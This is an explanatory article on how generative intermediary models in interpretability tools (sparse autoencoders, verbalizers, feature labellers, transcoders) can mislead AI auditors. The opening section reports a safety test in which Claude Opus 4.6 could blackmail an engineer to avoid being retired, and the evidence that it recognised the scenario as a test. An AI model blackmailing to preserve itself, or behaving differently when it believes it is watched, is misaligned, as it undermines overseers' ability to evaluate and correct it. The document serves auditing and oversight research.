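# How a generative model placed between an AI system and its auditor shapes what the auditor concludes

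## How a second model comes to stand between an AI system and its auditor

An auditor of an AI system investigates how the system behaves and why. The system's outputs often don't explain why, so auditors also examine its internals with interpretability methods. Many of these methods depend on a second trained model. The auditor reads the second model's output and uses it to draw a conclusion about the system.

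Anthropic tests its Claude language models in simulated scenarios before release. In one scenario, the model can infer from the material it is given that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. The testers watch whether the model blackmails him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning gave no hint that it took the scenario for a test. The researchers then extracted lists of numbers from inside Claude and had a second language model, which is half of a tool called a natural language autoencoder, turn them into English. The text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

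A second model, not Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the sentence. This model started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and then went through its own training. An auditor may well take the sentence for one of Claude's thoughts, because Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a way of turning those thoughts into text. Here Opus 4.6 is the target model, the system under audit, and the second model is the intermediary model. The auditor is the person who draws the conclusion, sometimes with an AI agent doing the reading.

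### Activations, and why nobody reads them raw

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs score well. The network computes in stages, called layers. A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of entries long. Each layer updates every list, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. After the final layer, the network converts the list at the last position into a prediction of the next token. An activation is the list at one layer and one position while the network processes an input. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that combines the numbers it receives into one number, which is large for some inputs and small for others.

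An activation is a list of numbers, and training never rewarded the network for making those numbers meaningful to a person. Early work on image models discouraged researchers from interpreting networks one neuron at a time. The best-known obstacle, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, which researchers use dictionary learning to separate. In practice, researchers train a second model to approximate the first in a form that is easier to interpret, then study the approximation.

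Researchers now dispute whether this detour is necessary. Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, and finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Against this, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, with the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron has one clear role and the detour is unnecessary, an auditor of a large model still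 has a great many neurons to label at every token, and often another language model does the labeling.

The need to look inside AI systems is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, an auditor learns less from reading its output.

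### The chain from target model to auditor

The target model processes an input, and a researcher records a signal from the model, such as an activation, a list of the passages on which a neuron fired, or a classifier's score. The intermediary turns this signal into a form the auditor can read and interpret. Most current tools use one of four kinds of intermediary.

| Intermediary | What it takes in | What it puts out |
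|---|---|---|
| Dictionary (sparse autoencoder) | One activation | A few active features with their strengths, and a rebuilt copy of the activation |
| Labeller (language model) | Passages on which a neuron or feature responds strongly | A word, phrase or sentence naming what they share |
| Image generator | A neuron's response or a classifier's score to aim for, sometimes with a starting image | Pictures that produce that response or score |
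| Verbalizer (language model) | One or more activations, sometimes with a question | Sentences about the activation |

A tool can also place more than one model between the system and the auditor. An auditor who sees that a feature labelled "deception" was active relies on one model, the dictionary, to identify the feature and on another, the labeller, to name it.

A sparse autoencoder differs from the other intermediary models because its decoder is too simple to compose a sentence or fill in a scene. The autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder selects the directions and their strengths, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, which is a linear operation. The decoder is "generative" only in the broad sense that it produces a stand-in for the original activation. For this reason,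 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that sparse autoencoders have less capacity to hallucinate than a verbalizer does. They say the same of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test an activation for one given piece of information. However, a linear tool may miss whatever the target model stores in a nonlinear form.

Even when a replacement model is simple, an explanation drawn from it is primarily an explanation of the replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a model's internal computation. The explanation holds for the original model only as far as the replacement matches it in the respect that matters.

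### Prior, hallucination and blind spot

An intermediary's prior is what it tends to output before, or regardless of, the evidence from the target model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an auditor who asks a verbalizer which country a person called Alice comes from. The activation may carry the target model's own information about Alice's origins, or it may carry little more than her name, in which case the verbalizer can still answer using information about Alice from its own training. The two answers look the same to the auditor. In tests designed so that the verbalizer had knowledge the target model lacked, the verbalizer fabricated answers from that knowledge.

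Hallucination is content in the output that the input does not support. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the target model had processed a sentence that gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real one. The verbalizer correctly described a real name following a stage name, but it invented the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames sound a little like Grizzell, so the verbalizer may have picked up a trace of the real name. In four publicly released verbalizers of this type, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims.

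A blind spot is something present in the target model that the intermediary cannot express or never learned to express. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the Gospel writer and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's automated description leaves the name out, because it covers only the inputs that activate the neuron, and "John" is in the output.

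### What happens when the signal is weak

Write *s* for the signal that the intermediary receives and *z* for its output. A verbalizer has no single fixed *z* for each *s*. It draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on the same activation can give different sentences. The proper description is therefore a distribution, *p*(*z*|*s*), the probability of output *z* given signal *s*. (A sparse autoencoder is the limiting case, with all the probability on one output.) Averaging over every signal that the intermediary meets gives the overall frequency of each output, which is the prior in numerical form:

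*p*(*z*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *p*(*z*|*s*), summed over all *s*

Now suppose the signals contain nothing the intermediary can use to tell one case from another. Then *p*(*z*|*s*) is the same for every *s*. Since *p*(*z*) is the average of *p*(*z*|*s*) over *s*, the two are equal, and the output is a draw from the prior.

Most signals are only partly informative. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on March 9, 2002. A verbalizer might report only that there was an award ceremony, or it might produce a fluent sentence with the wrong date or host. The paper lists the language-model prior of the network that writes the text as one possible cause.

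A hypothetical example shows how the second error can arise. Suppose an activation encodes a ceremony in June. The verbalizer reads the month correctly in a fraction *λ* of its runs. In the rest, it draws a month from its prior, which gives March a probability of 0.60 and June 0.05. It therefore reports June with probability *λ* + 0.05(1 − *λ*) and March with probability 0.60(1 − *λ*). When the signal is strong, with *λ* = 0.9, these probabilities are about 0.91 for June and 0.06 for March. When it is weak, with *λ* = 0.25, they are about 0.29 for June and 0.45 for March. The most likely report is now false, and its wording may give no sign of this. A correct report can also be uninformative. If the ceremony had been in March, a verbalizer that ignored the activation would still have named the right month in 60% of its runs.

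According to the data-processing inequality, if an intermediary's output depends on the target model's state only through a signal, the output cannot carry more information about that state than the signal does. If the host's name is missing from the activation, then a name in the report came from the intermediary's weights, the wording of the auditor's question, or random sampling. An intermediary can still be useful, because an auditor needs information in a readable form. The activation contains at least as much information about the target model's state as any text written from it alone, but in a form that nobody can read.

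Some tools break the condition "only through the signal". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a verbalizer from a copy of the target model, which researchers had trained on fake documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The verbalizer's further training included none of those documents, yet its explanations sometimes named the study. The copied weights already held knowledge of the study, so that information could reach the explanations through those weights as well as through the activation. An explanation that names the study is therefore good evidence that the target model had absorbed the documents, but weaker evidence that it was drawing on them when the researchers recorded the activation.

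### Scoring the copy

Two of the intermediaries in this chain, the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder, are types of autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into an internal code, and a decoder turns the code back into a copy. Copying would be trivial if the code could hold everything, so designers restrict the code to make the network find a compact description. A sparse autoencoder allows only a few dictionary entries to be active at once, while a natural language autoencoder uses a passage of English as the code.

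The difference between an activation and its copy is the reconstruction error, and the usual score built on it is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to copy) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)

A perfect copy scores 1. A decoder that ignores its input and always returns the mean activation scores 0.

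A toy network might produce four activations with two entries each: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 3² + 1² = 10 from it. An intermediary keeps the first entry and discards the second, producing the copies (3, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each copy is off by a squared distance of 1, so the score is high, at 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. But if the first entry encodes the topic of the text and the second encodes whether the target model treats the situation as a test, the intermediary has lost what the auditor wanted to know. A fact that matters greatly to an audit may account for very little of the variance. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

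### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right or fits the input text, and faithful if it correctly describes what the target model represents or computes. Šekrst and Geld put faithfulness in causal terms, requiring that an internal state actually play the role in producing the output that the explanation gives it.

Neither property guarantees the other. Anyone who read the transcript about Kyle might suspect a set-up, so the sentence about a constructed scenario is plausible whatever went on inside Claude Opus 4.6. Conversely, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt suggested it. Someone checking only the prompt would have judged those mentions unsupported, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data that explained them, in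 which prompts had been translated into English while the replies were still in the original language.

Comparing an explanation with a transcript is easy, but it tests only whether the explanation fits the text. Evidence that the explanation is faithful has to come from the target model or its history, and that evidence is incomplete for the sentence about the constructed scenario. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what the model believed. They made test prompts more realistic, and they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being under test. The verbalizer's mentions of testing mostly rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld answer that an internal state that merely registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded in the same way. The experiments support the claim that something inside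 Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they do not establish the stronger claim in the verbalizer's phrase "designed to manipulate me".

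## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out and what it imposes

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features with a strength for each, and the auditor reads their labels. It could not have produced the sentence "designed to manipulate me", but its list can still mislead the auditor. The list omits part of almost every activation, and the features that can appear on it depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder as well as on the target model.

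### Encoder, code, decoder and loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Their baseline design turns an activation *x* into a code *z*, and the code into a copy *x̂*:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

The encoder matrix *E* has one row per feature, so multiplying by it gives every feature a raw score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The code *z* holds the resulting strengths, most of which are zero. The decoder matrix *D* has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction in the dictionary, so *Dz* is the weighted sum of directions. The vectors *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

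loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by *λ*, a number the researcher chooses, so every active feature raises the loss. A TopK autoencoder drops this penalty. Its encoder keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which lets the researcher fix the number of active features directly.

Take a made-up target model whose activations have three entries, and a request about a French legal contract that produces the activation (4, 3, 1). The dictionary has four directions: (1, 0, 0) for French text, (0, 1, 0) for legal wording, (0.8, −0.6, 0) for cooking and (0, 0.6, −0.8) for poetry. With the offsets at zero and the encoder rows equal to the directions, the raw scores are 4, 3, 1.4 and 1. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 2 keeps the first two:

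(4, 3, 1) = 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

The auditor sees a list with the French text feature at 4 and the legal wording feature at 3. The last vector is the reconstruction error. If the third entry of the activation encodes that the contract is a forgery, that information does not appear on the list.

The baseline design would also understate the two strengths. With *λ* = 1, the loss for these two features is lowest at 3.5 and 2.5, because reducing the strengths slightly lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues list avoiding this shrinkage as one advantage of TopK.

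### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

A larger dictionary might have included a direction for forgery. Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as the number of features *n* grows, and found that the curve levels off above zero. They score the error as a share of the variance, so it equals one minus the fraction of variance explained. Their fitted formula for GPT-4 is

*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

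Only the first term contains *n*, and it shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features (*k* = 32), the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and 0.30 for one of 16 million. An infinitely large dictionary would still leave an error of about 0.20, a fifth of the variance. Raising *k* to 128 lowers this floor only to about 0.18. The floor is an extrapolation, and its cause is uncertain. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

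Estimates of how much the missing part matters to the target model's behaviour depend on the measure used. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the copies from their largest autoencoder in place of the original activations. On one common score, the copies preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. That score sets zero at the model's performance with the activation wiped out completely, which is so poor that even bad copies score well. On the measure Gao and colleagues preferred, GPT-4 running on the copies predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

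In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict the reconstruction error from the activation, using publicly released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. If the dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can often recover it from the activation. In the French contract example, a map that keeps the third entry and sets the other two to zero predicts the error exactly.

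The linear maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Only the linearly predictable part shrank, so the features that a larger dictionary would add must be in that part. Extending the fitted curves to still larger dictionaries splits it into absent features, which larger dictionaries would eventually capture, and a linear error that would persist.

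The nonlinear part affects the target model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part back to the copy, each restored those predictions roughly in proportion to its size. New autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear part and 54% when trained on the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were harder to interpret. A stronger method for choosing features from the existing dictionary cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones, so an auditor who finds a large error on a crucial sentence should not expect a bigger dictionary to fix it.

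### What the error does inside the target model

The size of a sparse autoencoder's error is, alone, a poor guide to its effect on the model. In a 2024 experiment that Engels and colleagues describe, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and separately with randomly altered versions equally far from the originals. The reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than the random alterations did.

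One explanation is geometric. Suppose a later part of the model computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights *w*. A change of length *r* that points along *w* shifts the sum by *r*‖*w*‖, while a change of the same length in a random direction typically shifts it by only about *r*‖*w*‖/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries. With thousands of entries, a random change therefore usually has little effect. Two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, instead compared autoencoder errors with changes pointing along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. So autoencoder errors are not unusually destructive compared with changes that resemble natural variation between inputs. But the model uses such variation to distinguish inputs, so the result gives an auditor no reason to ignore the errors.

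The point becomes practical when researchers draw circuit graphs. In such a graph, each node is an active feature and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another or to the output. The features do not add up to the full activation, so researchers add an error node, which puts the reconstruction error back. Suppose the target model in the French contract example computes a refusal score from the activation with weights (0.5, −1, 4), and refuses when the score is positive:

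| Node | Contribution to the refusal score |
|---|---|
| French text | +2 |
| Legal wording | −3 |
| Error node | +4 |
| Total | +3 |

The model refuses. An auditor who leaves out the error node gets a total of −1 and would expect the model to comply. If the auditor includes the error node, the total is right, but the main cause of the refusal has no label, and the auditor can report only that it lies outside the dictionary. The problem can also spread through the graph, since an error node at one layer can activate a labelled feature at the next.

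Engels and colleagues say the noise terms that circuit analysis relies on are large. They could explain at most about 10% of the error at one layer of Gemma 2 using the features of the components that feed into it.

A feature can also be missing from the list even though the dictionary contains it. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature just above the cutoff drops to zero when rewording the text raises another feature above it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features that look interpretable on the texts that activate them most can fail to activate on paraphrases of those texts. These failures are concentrated in rare features, and a feature's distance from the cutoff predicts them. As autoencoders grow, reconstruction can improve while features activate less reliably across paraphrases. An auditor searching for a rare feature should therefore try several wordings before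 concluding that it is inactive.

### Splitting and absorption

Sparsity also influences which features the dictionary contains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, review two such effects. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower features where a smaller dictionary has one. Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, can occur when a dictionary has both a general feature and a specific one. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" if "lion" has its own feature.

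Training can favour merging two features into one because the merged feature incurs a smaller penalty. Suppose the target model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial L and one for the animal. Reporting both takes two active features with strengths of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. Because "lion" always starts with L, a single "lion" feature that points along the sum reproduces the activation just as well, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The feature labelled "starts with L" then stays inactive on "lion", even though its label suggests it would be active.

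The same could happen to a feature that an auditor uses as an alarm. If the dictionary has a separate feature for flattering a user, a general deception feature might not activate whenever the deception takes the form of flattery. An inactive general feature is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, especially in a large dictionary with many narrow features.

### The geometry each encoder assumes

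*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces further blind spots to the encoder's formula. Each feature is active on a certain set of activations. It can single out a concept only if that set can take the shape of the region the concept occupies, and the encoder's formula limits which shapes are possible. The paper compares ReLU and TopK with JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that sets every score below a learned threshold to zero.

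| Encoder | Where a feature is active | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | In a group of wedges that widen away from the origin | Those that need more or fewer dimensions than the fixed number of active features suits |

Suppose a model encodes small, medium and large as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so any feature active for medium is also active for small or large. A TopK encoder uses the same number of features on every input, whether the concept needs one dimension or several. Switching encoders can reveal new concepts and hide others. Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both problems, and it identified concepts that the three other encoders they tested missed. They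 still conclude that no single architecture will be best for every model.

Concepts that a model represents as curved shapes raise a related problem. Earlier research found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that an autoencoder captures such a shape with a fixed group of directions whose combinations cover it. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so covering a circle takes at least three directions. If these are evenly spaced and the autoencoder mixes the nearest two for each day, every feature is active on four or five days. Such an autoencoder could reproduce the days perfectly, but an auditor who reads one feature at a time would find no feature specific to Tuesday and no sign that the days form a cycle.

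### Different dictionaries from the same activations

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. To compare the two dictionaries, they paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same match, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

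Only 42% of the features were shared between the two seeds. For a larger autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unmatched features scored lower on average for interpretability, but many were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match under the other seed responded to characters embedded in longer words. An auditor with only the second dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model has no representation of such citations.

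Autoencoders with the *λ* penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, and smaller dictionaries agreed more than larger ones. Longer training also increased agreement, and later work puts more weight on training length. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracks reconstruction and agreement between seeds in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise finds that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can look finished while agreement is still close to chance. Some of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose measured may therefore come from stopping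 training too early.

More training cannot settle every case, because the loss sometimes has many perfect solutions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest situation, in which every activation is a multiple *a* of a single direction **v**. Choose a direction **u** perpendicular to **v** and an angle *θ*, and give the dictionary two features:

**d**₊ = cos *θ* **v** + sin *θ* **u**  and  **d**₋ = cos *θ* **v** − sin *θ* **u**

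When *a* is positive, each feature has strength *a*/(2 cos *θ*). The two **u** parts cancel and the **v** parts add up to *a***v**, which reproduces the activation exactly. (Two more features, pointing the opposite way, handle negative *a*.) Every angle between 0° and 90° works, so there are infinitely many solutions. At 80°, each feature has a similarity of only 0.17 to **v**, the only direction in the activations. If a second dictionary uses a different perpendicular direction, its features have a similarity of about 0.03 to those of the first. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the loss of a TopK autoencoder is the same for both.

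Synthetic data allow a direct check because the researchers know the true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on such data and counted how many of the 22 well-represented true features had a match in the dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.90.

| Active features (*k*) | Reconstruction loss | Share of true features recovered |
|---|---|---|
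| 4 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |

The autoencoder with the highest loss recovered all of these features, and the one with the lowest loss recovered about a tenth of them. The paper attributes the decline to interference among features that are active at the same time. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so an auditor cannot make this comparison, and an autoencoder they choose for its low loss may have the less accurate dictionary.

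### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation at one point in a network. A related model, the transcoder, takes a layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output through a sparse code. Researchers can replace the original layers with transcoders and trace circuits through the resulting replacement model. But a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation than the layer uses, so the traced circuits may differ from those in the original model.

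Suppose a layer in the target model receives two binary signals. The first, *p*, is 1 when the user asks for a password, and the second, *q*, is 1 when the user lacks permission to have it. The layer computes max(0, *p* + *q* − 1), which is 1 only if both signals are 1, and this output triggers a refusal. Now suppose that in the transcoder's training data, everyone who asks for a password lacks permission. A transcoder with a single feature that copies *p* then has no reconstruction error on any training example. The circuit graph shows a password request leading to a refusal but doesn't show that the refusal also depends on permission.

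When a user with permission asks, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so the layer outputs 0 but the transcoder outputs 1. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a low error on ordinary text whether the transcoder works like the layer, but can find out by changing *p* and *q* separately in the target model.

### Checking features on the target model

Despite these problems, a linear dictionary has advantages over an intermediary that writes prose. It presumably has less room to hallucinate, and an auditor can compute the reconstruction error for any activation to see how much the list omits.

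The most important advantage is that an auditor can test a feature on the target model. The auditor adds the feature's direction to the original activation, or subtracts it, and runs the model's later layers on the result. In the French contract example, each unit of legal wording lowers the refusal score by 1. This is a fact about the target model. The dictionary only provides the direction to test, so the effect would be the same even if another seed had produced a dictionary without this feature.

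The test shows how a direction affects the model's output, but doesn't establish what the direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task, but whose sum steers the model towards an unrelated one. If a feature produces flattery at one strength, an auditor therefore cannot assume that it will produce more flattery at twice the strength, or the same flattery when combined with another feature.

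Removing features can mislead as well. In the one-direction proof from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, with *θ* = 80° and *a* = 1, removing both features leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves about 8.3, because nothing cancels the part of the remaining feature that is perpendicular to the data. An auditor who tested the features one at a time would see two large effects, although each feature is almost perpendicular to the only direction in the data. Results from single features are more convincing when the auditor has also removed related features together and tried several intervention strengths.

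### Doing without the dictionary

Reading neurons directly, as some of the work in the previous section proposes, would remove several of the problems above. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the list of numbers that the layers pass along. The contributions of all the neurons in a block therefore add up exactly to the block's output, so there is no reconstruction error. There is also no second training run whose seed could change the units.

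Cammarata argues that the early evidence against neurons came largely from flaws in one image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. Seemingly arbitrary mixtures often develop gradually. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single function.

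Shone and Dunlap also answer two further objections to using neurons as units of analysis in Part 1 of their study. They find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The number of neurons is still a difficulty. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The 92.2% covers only the neurons in the chosen experts. The model also has a shared expert that is always on, and inneratom-ai points out that when it is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In the largest Gemma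 3 model, it takes about 286,000 neurons per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting of tokens, though inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

To explain one behaviour, an auditor needs far less than a full account of what the model does with a token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. These circuits avoid the mismatch that a transcoder can introduce. In the practical tests in Part 2, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons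 to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

Working with neurons leaves fewer steps between the target model and the auditor, but some remain. Shone and Dunlap interpret what a neuron adds with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages the model's sensitivity to small changes over many token positions, which gives one linear map per layer. Some of those positions add noise to the average, so the readout is an approximation. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, a Claude agent or a similarity search also chose neurons based partly on automated descriptions.

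## Neuron and feature labels written by a language model

An auditor who reads a list of active features or neurons depends on their labels. One autoencoder can have millions of features (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). People cannot label that many, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The labeller sees only a sample of the texts on which a unit (a neuron or a feature) is active, so it can mislabel the unit even when the autoencoder has learned good features.

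Labels for the same unit can differ. Neuron 1774 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has three labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such units. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "numbers and their related units". Users contributed the other two, one about numbers that go with a percentage, especially in parentheses, and one about two-digit numbers that are often percentages. How an auditor expects the neuron to respond to "15 kilometres" would depend on which label they read. Neuronpedia lists no score for any of the three.

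### Explain, simulate and score

The standard procedure goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, lay out the steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and recorded the activations. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and had it write a short label. They then gave the label to a simulator, which was GPT-4 again, and had it predict the neuron's activation on every token of an evaluation text. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

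*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

The sums run over all tokens, and *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so the usual test set contains five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Researchers call this top-and-random scoring.

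According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores fell sharply as the target model grew.

A label may score low because the neuron has no simple description, because the labeller missed it, or because the simulator applied a good label badly. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did, but Paulo and colleagues later found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones.

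### Cheaper tests of a label

Simulation is expensive because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that this precision is mostly wasted on sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on nearly all text, so they treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier instead. The table compares the costs of scoring each feature on 100 passages with Llama 70B.

| Score | What the scoring model sees besides the label | What it has to decide | Cost per 100,000 features |
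|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | How active the feature is on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | A whole passage | Whether the feature is active anywhere in it | $588 |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the label describes the marked tokens | $676 |

A common way to score the last two is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating passages with a "yes" + share of the other passages with a "no")

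For features of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median accuracy of about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. The median for randomly chosen labels was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

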